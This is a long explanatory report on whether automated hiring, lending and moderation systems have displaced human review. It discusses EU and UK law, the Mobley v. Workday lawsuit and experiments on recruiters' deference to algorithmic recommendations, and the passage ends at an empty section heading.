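# Whether automated decision systems in hiring, lending and content moderation reduce quality checks and human review

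## How automated decisions are made and where they can be checked

An automated decision system is software that scores, ranks, accepts or refuses people or content, whether or not a person confirms the result. Some apply a fixed rule, such as rejecting every applicant who lacks a work permit. Others use machine learning. A developer trains a model on past cases, and the model then predicts something about a new case, such as whether a borrower will repay. Employers use these systems to narrow down job applications, lenders use them to approve and price loans, and social media platforms use them to find and remove posts that break their rules.

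Automated decision systems are now common in hiring, lending and content moderation. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites a 2021 survey of American, British and German employers in which 94% used some automated tool to filter or rank candidates. Upstart, an American lending marketplace, reported that 91% of the loans on its platform in the first half of 2026 were fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart". *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that the eight largest social media platforms in the European Union filed 630 million records of moderation actions in the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. Software handled some of these actions alone, and a person was involved in others.

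The concern is that the savings from automation came from doing less checking. A quality check is any procedure that looks for errors, such as verifying documents, re-checking a sample of decisions or auditing the system. Human review is narrower and requires a person to examine an individual case with the information, time and authority to change its outcome. If the person does not examine the case or cannot change the outcome, the review is only nominal, though the law has its own tests for this.

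### A job application

Online job applications often open with yes-or-no knockout questions. Auburn University, explaining its own hiring forms, gives the example of whether the applicant holds a bachelor's degree. The wrong answer ends the application immediately. Workable's hiring software logs such a rejection as "Auto-disqualified" and lists no user as responsible. The software makes no prediction at this stage and uses only the applicant's answer, so it rejects a graduate who clicks "no" by mistake just as it rejects someone without a degree.

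Applicants who get through receive a score. This score may be a keyword match between résumé and vacancy, as in the hiring process that *Better Together* (2025) describes, or a prediction from a model trained on earlier hires, or a mark for a test or recorded interview. In its *Key findings* on automated recruitment, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles and gives a personality assessment to everyone who meets the basic requirements.

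The scores then become a ranked list or a set of colours. One manager described in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* could open every candidate's answers but looked mainly at those marked green, and only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. Other employers set a threshold, and the ICO's *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns that an application below it may fail before any recruiter sees it.

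No one meets the candidates until after the initial screening. In the data behind *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025), a typical posting drew 233 applicants, of whom about 36 passed the initial screening, 7 got past the first interview and 2 received offers. Roughly 85% of applicants therefore left the process at screening, the stage where employers most often use algorithms.

Software can also shape hiring before anyone applies. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters and found that generative AI was drafting job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics. A recruiter who personally reads every application may still be judging applicants by criteria that AI drafted.

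### A loan application

Upstart (2020) described its process in a filing to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American consumer finance regulator. A borrower supplies personal details and consents to a credit report. The partner bank's eligibility rules first screen out anyone who doesn't meet the baseline. A model built on more than 800 variables and 9 million repayment events then estimates the risks of default and early repayment for each combination of loan amount and duration.

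That estimate determines the applicant's interest rate, and the platform declines the applicant if the rate exceeds the lending programme's cap. According to the CFPB (2020), approval follows "if the assigned interest rate falls within the parameters" of the lender's programme.

The document check is the last step before final acceptance. It matters because the usual American credit score doesn't include the borrower's salary or employer, as *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) points out. Lenders often get this information from the borrower, and they typically ask for proof of income on larger loans. By 2026 Upstart was also using AI to verify income and identity. Verification by software is still a quality check, though it is not human review. The 91% figure therefore counts loans that no Upstart employee handled, but that software may still have verified.

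### A post

Platforms often review a post after it is published, when software scans it or another user reports it. Detection and decision are separate steps. Software may flag a post for a moderator to decide on, or flag it and remove it automatically. If the platform removes the post, the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to file a statement of reasons in a public database, and the person who posted it can appeal. A second review then upholds the removal or restores the post.

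Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who all work at Meta, write in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that automated systems decide "essentially every eligible item" within their scope unless the law requires a person to decide. They say human effort has moved from deciding cases to measurement, with experts judging a random sample of decisions and reporting an error rate to management and regulators. The paper is theoretical and has no staffing figures, so this is an insiders' description, not a measurement.

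Content moderation differs from hiring and lending in what happens by default. A post stays up unless a person or system objects to it, while a job or loan application goes nowhere unless a person or system approves it. When cases are neglected, bad posts therefore stay up and good applicants miss out on jobs and loans.

### Five places for a check

| Where the check sits | Hiring | Lending | Moderation |
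|---|---|---|---|
| On the facts submitted | Confirm the degree or work permit | Confirm income and identity | Confirm that a user's report fits the post |
| On the case before the decision | A recruiter reads the application | An underwriter reads the file | A moderator looks before removal |
| On appeal | A rejected candidate asks for a second look | A refused borrower asks for reconsideration | The author contests the removal |
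| On a sample of past decisions | The employer re-reads some rejections | The lender re-examines some files | Experts re-judge a random sample |
| On the system as a whole | Test for bias and for predictive value | Compare predicted with actual defaults | Estimate how much violating content users still see |

Verifying facts guards against false inputs, which careful reading can't reveal if they are plausible. Reading the case before the decision can stop a mistake before it affects anyone, so the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, treats real-time oversight as the most consequential kind. But its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also cautions that adding a human "does not inherently ensure better outcomes".

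Appeals expose errors in only one direction, because applicants don't contest being hired and users don't contest a decision to leave up their violating posts. They can still establish a minimum error rate for the decisions people do contest. In a worked example from Agarwal and colleagues, a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals on appeal. If those reversals were correct, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, however few users appealed. A small number of successful appeals shows little about the error rate, since most affected users may not have appealed.

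Auditors can sample past decisions only if records exist. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency where an analyst picks search keywords for each vacancy, software ranks the candidates, and the analyst decides the final shortlist. The agency did not document the choice of keywords, so auditors cannot inspect it later. There was also no feedback loop to detect discriminatory outcomes after the shortlist went to the employer.

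Some checks assess the whole system rather than individual cases. As a condition of its 2020 letter, the CFPB required Upstart to test its model periodically for adverse impact and for accuracy by group, to file performance reports, and to give notice of significant changes. Ethical review is another such check, in which people assess whether an organisation should use a system at all, and on what terms, given the harm it may do.

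An organisation can sharply cut checking at one of these points and add staff at another. Because checking is not a single quantity, it can fall at one point and still rise overall.

### Two kinds of error

A wrongful refusal occurs when an employer or lender rejects a suitable applicant, or a platform removes a permitted post. A wrongful acceptance occurs when an employer hires someone unsuitable, a lender approves a loan that will default, or a platform leaves a violating post up. With any given scoring method, reducing one type of error usually increases the other.

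Imagine 100 loan applicants whose futures are somehow known:

| Score | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 38 | 2 |
| 60–79 | 24 | 6 |
| 40–59 | 12 | 8 |
| Below 40 | 4 | 6 |

With a cut-off of 60, the lender approves 70 people, 8 of whom default, and refuses 16 people who would have repaid. Raising the cut-off to 80 reduces defaults to 2 but increases wrongful refusals to 40. Lowering it to 40 results in 16 defaults and 4 wrongful refusals.

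The best cut-off depends on whose losses are counted. Of the three, 60 costs the lender least if a default costs it three times as much as the profit lost on a wrongful refusal, and 80 costs it least if a default costs five times as much. This calculation leaves out the applicant's loss from being refused. When a lender reports fewer defaults after automating, the system may have become more accurate, or someone may just have changed the cut-off.

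Reducing both kinds of error at once requires better information, which a check can add. Suppose the cut-off stays at 60, but an underwriter reads the 20 files scored from 40 to 59 and approves 10 of the 12 good borrowers and 2 of the 8 bad ones. Wrongful refusals fall from 16 to 6, and wrongful acceptances rise from 8 to 10. Total errors fall from 24 to 16, fewer than with any of the three cut-offs alone or with an underwriter who guessed at random.

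A real lender does not have the second half of that table. With a cut-off of 60, it sees 70 loans and 8 defaults, but it cannot see that 16 of the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because outcomes are visible only for accepted cases and errors among the refused stay hidden. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) observes that an employer likewise cannot see the job performance of someone it never hired. *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2022) describes how the problem reinforces itself when lenders use the results of approved loans to build the next scoring model. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved borrowers misrepresented a credit algorithm's accuracy for applicants as a whole. Wrongful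 refusals are easier to check in content moderation, since an expert can still read a removed post. Partial remedies exist, but without them an organisation's own records will tend to show wrongful acceptances but not wrongful refusals.

### The displacement claim

The displacement claim is that automation adopted for efficiency reduced checks and human review, and that errors rose or went uncorrected as a result. Each of its three parts could be true without the others.

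The ICO comes close to accepting that automation has reduced checks in hiring when it describes automated tools as "explicitly designed to reduce human labour". It also cites a survey by the background-checking firm Zinc, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely. But less labour does not necessarily mean fewer checks, and measuring a fall requires knowing how much review took place before. Li and colleagues cite a study of software engineering recruitment in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. If that is what automation replaced, less review was lost than the 37% suggests. The ICO's own evidence is also limited. It comes from just over 30 employers who volunteered, according to the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, and it covers their procedures, not what happened to candidates.

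Checks can shrink after automation for reasons other than efficiency, so the second part of the claim, that efficiency was the cause, doesn't follow from the timing alone. Several of the recruiters who spoke to Surati and colleagues had turned to automated filters because applicants were using AI to send large numbers of irrelevant applications. With that many applications, recruiters would probably have struggled to keep spending 31 seconds on each résumé even without the filters.

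The last part, that errors rose or went uncorrected, covers two different outcomes, because more errors can go uncorrected even when fewer are made. Suppose human screeners make 100 mistakes and later correct 40, while a system that replaces them makes 80 and the organisation corrects 10. The system makes fewer mistakes but leaves 70 people with an uncorrected one, compared with 60 before. Comparing only the raw accuracy of people and machines would not show this increase.

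Less human work does not necessarily mean lower quality, because the people may have been poor at the task. Li and colleagues studied applicants for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 firm and estimated what share of those selected for interview would be hired. The share was 10% when human screeners chose, 32% when a standard predictive model chose, and 27% with a model designed to take chances on unfamiliar candidates. Both models needed less human screening than the firm's existing practice. The hiring rates are estimates because the firm never interviewed many of the applicants the models preferred, and they measure whether the firm's interviewers approved of candidates, not whether those candidates would do the job well. The models also differed in whom they selected. The standard model would have cut the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those interviewed from 9.4% to 4.2%,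 while the other would have raised it to 24.3%.

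## When a person's involvement counts as review

A manager who glances at an application marked red and then rejects it has taken part in the decision, but may not have reviewed anything. Several laws now depend on that difference, but they place the person at different points in the process, so an arrangement that satisfies one can fail another.

### The legal tests

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it or the person explicitly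 consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but nominal human review does not take a decision outside it. If it did, an employer could avoid the rule by paying someone to click "confirm". Europe's data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidance that oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

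The test is harder to apply when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman whose loan application a bank then refused. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weightings as a trade secret and said that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled (case C-634/21) that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low.

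The Court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but it would owe no explanation because it would not have made the decision. The Court did not specify how much reliance is "strong", but its ruling means that a decision can count as automated even if a person acts on it afterwards. On the Court's reasoning, an underwriter who refuses everyone below a given score may only be carrying out the credit agency's decision.

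Content moderation has a looser rule. The Digital Services Act lets a platform remove a post using software alone. If the user complains, Article 20 requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means. The Act therefore guarantees human involvement only after removal, and only for users who complain. "Supervision" is vague, so a platform might argue that one employee watching a queue of software-generated replies is enough. But if that employee never opens a complaint, it is hard to see how the decisions are not solely automated.

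Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include tools that filter job applications or assess creditworthiness but not, in general, tools that moderate content. The overseer must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The overseer must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when checking it would have shown it to be wrong. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires anyone to read each application, so an employer with trained overseers and a working override button could still reject thousands of people whose applications nobody opened.

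These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have let people appeal an adverse decision about a job or a loan, with human review where technically feasible. The state delayed that law to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027 and keeps a qualified right to human review.

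### Employers who thought a person was deciding

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has now rewritten Article 22. Under rules in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The law firm DLA Piper describes the reform as a shift from a general prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards. Employers used to need consent or contractual necessity to automate a rejection, but can now rely on their legitimate interests. The stricter rules still apply to special category data, such as health information. For solely automated decisions, employers must tell candidates about the decision, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human review on request.

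The reform makes it easier for an employer to decide without a person, provided the employer acknowledges doing so. Evidence that the ICO published on 31 March 2026 suggests that many employers do not realise they are doing this. The regulator spoke to its volunteer employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions". According to DLA Piper's summary of the report, most of the employers thought they were using decision support, with a person making the decision. The ICO looked at whether that person could exercise real influence before the decision took effect, and had the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

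"Likely" is the ICO's word. The ICO did not audit or investigate these employers, and a sample of about 30 volunteers cannot show how common the mistake is. Volunteers may well be more careful than other employers, in which case the problem is worse elsewhere, but they may also have come forward because they used a lot of automation. The study does establish that employers can make this mistake in good faith. A manager who receives a score, looks at it and clicks "reject" can sincerely believe that a human made the decision.

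When an employer wrongly believes that someone has reviewed an application, the candidate can lose two checks. No one examines the application before the decision, and the employer has little reason to tell the candidate that the decision was automated or to offer a review afterwards. The ICO therefore concluded that employers would need more safeguards than its evidence suggested they had.

An employer in this position can either introduce real human involvement for every candidate or concede that software decides and provide the safeguards. DLA Piper expects many employers with large numbers of applicants to concede, because involving a person properly in every case is so demanding. Conceding would replace a nominal check with an appeal, which could increase the amount of human review that actually takes place if enough rejected candidates asked for it.

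### The 950 applications nobody read

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. Software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications carefully and picks ten people to interview. Those 50 applicants had human review by any of the tests above, but the other 950 were ruled out by their ranking without anyone reading their applications.

Being able to open an application doesn't count as reviewing it. A recruiter may have access to every application, but if they don't open number 700, they know only that applicant's place in the ranking.

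Another answer is that the employer decided, by choosing to read 50 applications and not 100. That choice explains why there were 950 rejections but not who was rejected, since the employer could have set the number before anyone applied. The ranking determined who was rejected. In the language of the SCHUFA ruling, the employer drew on the ranking about as strongly as possible, because it used nothing else for these applicants.

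The ICO likewise says that employers who include meaningful human involvement must apply it consistently to all candidates within a hiring stage. If a recruiter reviews only the top 50 candidates, however carefully, the rejection of the rest is therefore still not a human decision. Article 14 of the AI Act is easier to satisfy here, since the recruiter could have overridden the ranking at any time.

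A good objection is that, before the employer bought the software, the recruiter may have read only the first 50 applications to arrive. Nobody read the other 950 then either, and it would be odd to say that the inbox had made the decision about them. The objection is right about the amount of review, because an employer that replaces arrival order with a ranking has not reduced how much people review.

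The rejections are different, though. An applicant who was too late was unlucky and may be early next time, but one with a low rank was assessed and did badly, which may happen again wherever employers use the same software. If the ranking is any good, it also puts more suitable people in front of the recruiter than arrival order did. So the number of unread applications could stay the same while the recruiter's choices improved and a few suitable applicants were wrongly ranked low at one employer after another.

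At the 31 seconds per résumé that Li and colleagues cite, reading all 950 applications would take a little over eight hours. At five minutes each, it would take about two working weeks. Eight hours is feasible for many vacancies, but 31 seconds per résumé may be too short to catch the software's mistakes. This is one reason a legal test that covers the reviewer's authority and competence, but not the time spent, leaves room for nominal review.

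A quicker check is to read a random sample of the 950. If 60 of them are suitable, a sample of 100 would contain about six on average and take under an hour to skim, whereas rereading the top 50 would find none of the 60. Sampling would not help most of them, but the employer would learn that the ranking was missing good people, and roughly how many.

### Mobley v. Workday

In the American lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday sells hiring software that employers put on their own websites. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through such sites since 2017 and been rejected every time.

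Part of the case rests on the timing of the rejections. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) records that Mobley applied to one company at 12:55 a.m. and had his rejection by 1:50 a.m. Other rejections also arrived outside business hours. Judge Rita Lin held that emails in the middle of the night supported "a plausible inference that the decision was automated". On a motion to dismiss, an American judge must take the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, and "plausible" means less than "probable", so she did not find that any particular rejection was automated.

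In a 2025 brief, Workday replied that its customers make the decisions. It said that employers choose which features to switch on and can still review every application individually. They can add knockout questions, such as whether the applicant is willing to relocate, and set the software to send the resulting rejections immediately or later. They can also sort applicants into groups and send rejections in bulk. Workday says that none of these features involves AI making a decision.

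A rejection email sent within an hour, in the middle of the night, is decent evidence that no one read the application, though a recruiter in another time zone could have done so. It is much weaker evidence that an AI model judged the applicant, because a simple knockout question would produce the same email at the same hour. A slow rejection doesn't show that a person was involved, either. Mobley says Hewlett Packard rejected him the month after he applied for a job much like the one he was already doing there on contract. A recruiter might have considered him during that time, or the employer might have sent a bulk rejection at the end of it.

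Workday also concedes in its brief that some employers may read only the applications of candidates recommended by someone they know. An application can therefore be available for review without being reviewed. An employer that works this way could leave most applications unread while Workday truthfully says that the employer is in charge.

In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin held that software can take part in a hiring decision without automatically rejecting anyone. One Workday feature compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin wrote that a person with a "low" score could count as having been denied a recommendation even if a recruiter made the final choice. She left open whether a "good" or "fair" score would count too.

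She said that a software maker would not be responsible if its product only applied the employer's own criteria. For example, the maker of a spreadsheet would not be responsible if an employer used it to sort applicants by date of birth and reject everyone over 40. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools do more, using machine learning to assess who should advance. By the same reasoning, a ranking that keeps a recruiter from seeing 950 applicants would be part of the hiring decision, unless it applied only the employer's criteria.

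The judge's main reason resembles the Court of Justice's in SCHUFA. At a hearing, she asked about liability if a vendor knowingly sold a tool that screened out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers who used it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Judge Lin, of the Northern District of California, wrote that it then appeared that "no party would be liable". She reasoned that a vendor can be liable as the employer's agent when the employer has delegated a traditional hiring function to it, whether a person or a program does the work. She dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally, the latter because he had alleged no facts that showed intent. She allowed his claims that the tools have a discriminatory effect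 to proceed.

The later rulings have mostly favoured the applicants. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday had objected that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, and that hundreds of millions of people might be eligible. HR Dive reports that in March 2026 she held that federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, but dismissed some of the state law and disability claims with permission to amend them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the amended California claims survived that June. Lin rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable under Californian law only if its customers were. The latest ruling, listed under 6 July 2026 on Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*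 case page, refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age discrimination question.

No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, or whether any of them rejected Mobley. On 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked Lin to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the nationwide classes the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability. Workday says there is "no evidence" that its AI ever scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' own expert did not analyse age because the plaintiffs' data did not include it. A hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

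The plaintiffs' statements in the Workday lawsuit cover 112 employers that had switched on a challenged AI feature and nearly 500 that had not. Workday says applicants were rejected or heard nothing back in both groups. That claim comes from the defendant, and it doesn't show that the two groups rejected people at the same rate or rejected the same kinds of people. But if the figures are right, roughly four in five of these employers turned people away without the AI that the lawsuit blames. Applicants cannot tell whether a model, a knockout question or an overworked recruiter was responsible.

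### What review is for

Mobley could win without recruiters reading any more résumés, because the case is about who must answer for a rejection. Accountability is only one reason people want a person involved. They also want review because it can correct mistakes and gives the applicant a hearing.

These purposes call for different arrangements. If the aim is to correct errors, the checker need not in principle be human, and a second program that caught more wrongful refusals than a recruiter would be the better choice. A hearing is harder to automate because it lets the applicant add something the file lacks, such as the reason for a gap in employment, and needs someone who can act on what they hear. Responsibility may not require anyone to read the case, since the law can hold an employer or a vendor liable for decisions that nobody examined. Nominal review can even weaken responsibility,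 when an organisation blames the result on a reviewer who had only a score and thirty seconds to consider it.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,919 American job seekers that tested whether applicants care about anything beyond the correction of errors. Each participant made eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision and whether the system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. They also varied whether it offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the outset, a human re-review after rejection, and an independent bias audit. Because they varied each feature separately, they could estimate how much it alone changed the chance that a job seeker would pick a system.

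| Change to the system | Rise in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human re-review after rejection | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation available from the outset | 12.9 |
| Explanation of the decision | 12.8 |
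| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Putting a human into the decision was therefore worth about as much to these job seekers as removing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. More tellingly, Wang and colleagues found that the value of re-review did not increase when the system made more mistakes. Their estimate of the change was close enough to zero to rule out a rise of even 3 points. If people wanted an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, the rise should have been much larger. At its simplest, an appeal would be worth three times as much in a system that wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants as in one that rejects 10%, or about 23 points compared with 8, given the average value of 15.6.

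That is strong evidence against the simplest version of the error-correction account, but it doesn't establish that people value a hearing for its own sake. The job seekers learned that a re-review was available, but not how well it worked. Some may have assumed that a company whose software made many mistakes would also run a poor appeal, which would make an appeal seem less valuable in the very cases where the error-correction account predicts it should matter most. The lowest error rate was 10%, so even the best system left plenty to correct. The choices were also hypothetical, and an appeal took the applicant no time or effort.

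People may accept an automated filter and still choose a system with a person in it when offered one. The ICO's research on public attitudes in Britain found that people were generally comfortable with automated filtering of CVs but warier of profiling, such as online behavioural assessments.

The job seekers did not much mind at which stage a person was involved. When AI screens first and a human chooses among those who pass, the human never sees the people the software rejects, as in the case of the 950. Yet the job seekers' preference for this arrangement was about nine-tenths as strong as their preference for a human who decides after hearing the AI's suggestions. An employer could therefore gain most of the goodwill that comes from involving a person without giving rejected applicants any human review. Even a person who sees every application improves the decision only by disagreeing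 with the software when it is wrong, and reviewers often defer to it.

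## Whether recruiters correct the machine or follow it

Automation bias means following a machine when checking would have shown it to be wrong. It can make human review a formality without changing anything an employer usually counts. Suppose a recruiter reads 100 applications a day and decides each one unaided. The employer then adds software that marks every application "advance" or "reject". The recruiter still opens all 100 and works the same hours, so the staffing figures stay the same. The recruiter can also overrule any mark, but now reads to confirm it instead of to reach a decision.

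An employer that instead uses the override rate, which is the share of machine recommendations that reviewers change, will count right and wrong changes together. If the software is wrong about 15 of the 100 applicants, a recruiter who overrides it 10 times may have corrected 10 mistakes, leaving 5, or reversed 10 correct decisions, raising the total to 25. Following the software isn't always automation bias either, because the software may be right. To tell correction from deference, the employer therefore has to measure both how often recruiters depart from the software and how often they are right when they do.

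### How often people follow

The highest rates of agreement come from an online experiment on racial bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 Americans four minutes to read five résumés for a job and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had matched all four on quality. The fifth was plainly unqualified, to catch participants who weren't paying attention. Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other.

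The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control the bias. With no recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants favoured White and non-White candidates about equally. When the AI recommended only the White candidates for a well-paid job, White candidates got the extra place 90% of the time, and non-White candidates got it about as often when the AI recommended only them. For low-paid jobs, both figures were around 85%.

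Wilson and colleagues also tested a milder bias, based on how three real language models had ranked résumés, and here participants hardly departed from the AI. For well-paid jobs, the AI favoured White candidates about 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time.

The 90% figure is easy to misread because the AI recommended two people and participants had to choose three, so someone who followed it completely still picked one candidate from the other group. The effect was still large. The results imply that when the AI recommended only White candidates for a well-paid job, a non-White candidate's chance of an interview fell from about 75% to 55%, while a White candidate's rose from about 75% to 95%.

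The candidates were equally qualified, so either choice was defensible and careful reading would not have revealed a mistake. Participants may have used the recommendation to break a tie. The discrimination lies in the pattern across many shortlists, and each participant saw only one shortlist at each level of bias. A recruiter handling one vacancy at a time is in much the same position, so reading each application carefully may not expose a biased system. Re-checking a large sample of past decisions is more likely to expose it.

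The participants came from an online research panel and were not HR professionals. Many had hired or managed people before, but in an exploratory analysis this experience made no detectable difference. They received a flat fee, and their choices affected no real applicants. Some were careless, and the researchers discarded 345 of the original 2,300 trials because the participant had chosen the unqualified candidate. They discarded more because of an error in the recommendations, leaving 1,526 trials.

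Professional recruiters with money at stake were more independent. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual hourly rates and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job on mathematical ability alone. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, and so knew which decisions were correct.

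Some recruiters had no AI. The others had a system that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and the instructions told them which. Everyone practised on 12 applications with feedback, then judged 32 without feedback. The table adds Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without AI.

| Recruiter's assistance | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Time per application |
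|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 72% | 20 seconds |
| AI right about 75% of the time | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| AI right about 85% of the time | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| AI almost always right | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters sensibly followed the more accurate systems more often. But they still rejected about 15% of the recommendations from a system they knew was right more than 99% of the time, so they were not simply approving everything.

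### Whether an override helps

Recruiters with the 85% system did more harm than good by overriding it. In every 100 applications, they departed from its advice on about 26 and judged about 74 correctly, 11 fewer than if they had always followed it. By a rough calculation from these averages, they corrected about 8 of the system's 15 mistakes and overrode about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations. Recruiters with the 75% system overrode it far more often and ended up about as accurate as the system alone. Collins (2024) critiques the experiment in *Human-AI collaboration* and concludes that employers should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

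Dell'Acqua draws a different lesson, that better AI can lead to worse decisions because people stop trying. Checking takes effort, so a recruiter will bother only if the machine is likely enough to be wrong. For example, a recruiter who checks only when the chance of a mistake is above 20% will check a system that is right 75% of the time but accept the answers of one that is right 85% of the time. If checking always finds the correct answer, the recruiter will make no mistakes with the weaker system and 15 in every 100 decisions with the better one.

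That argument depends on people being good at checking. Dell'Acqua assumes, to keep the model simple, that effort always produces the right answer, but the recruiters who worked without AI were right only 72% of the time. An employer gains little from keeping such recruiters alert unless they can tell which of the machine's recommendations to doubt.

The evidence that better AI made recruiters put in less effort is also mixed. Recruiters with the 75% system spent 10 seconds longer on each application than those with no AI, a clear difference. Those with the 85% system spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so it would be more accurate to say that the weaker system increased effort than that the better one measurably reduced it below its usual level.

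The difference in correct decisions between the two groups, 75% against 74%, could easily be chance. Dell'Acqua found a clearer gap on a ten-point scale that also took account of recruiters' confidence. The recruiters with the weaker system scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Collins doubts that this would replicate. He also points out that the instructions said the better system made "a few mistakes" and the weaker one "some mistakes", so it isn't clear what recruiters were reacting to.

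Older data from real employers also suggest that managers override too much. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that had introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. An algorithm turned each applicant's answers into a green, yellow or red score. The firms encouraged managers to consider the score but let them hire anyone. New hires stayed about 25% longer once the test was in use, which mattered because half of these firms' workers left within about three months, after weeks of paid training.

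To measure how often managers went against the test, the researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired one applicant over another with a better colour. They then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow was hired over two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so this manager's exception rate is one in three.

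The average exception rate across the firms was 22%, and it varied widely among 445 managers. Hoffman and colleagues found that managers with higher exception rates hired people who left sooner. If managers had overridden the test only when they noticed something it missed, those who did so more often should have hired better people. The researchers also found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for higher output, though they could measure output per hour for only about a quarter of the hires.

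The researchers could see who started work but not who received an offer. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green applicant had turned the job down would therefore appear to have overridden the test. People may also soon leave the kinds of jobs that good applicants refuse, which could create the same pattern without any bad judgement by managers. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing managers at the same location, where pay and conditions should be similar. The result also describes managers' overall habits, so some individual exceptions may have been excellent decisions.

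These two studies complicate the displacement claim. If people override a reasonably good system badly, an employer that allows fewer overrides may make fewer mistakes despite losing some human review. But both studies compared people with systems on a narrow target, maths ability in one and length of employment in the other. Neither tested whether recruiters would notice a system measuring the wrong thing or treating a group of applicants unfairly.

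### Correcting an unbalanced shortlist

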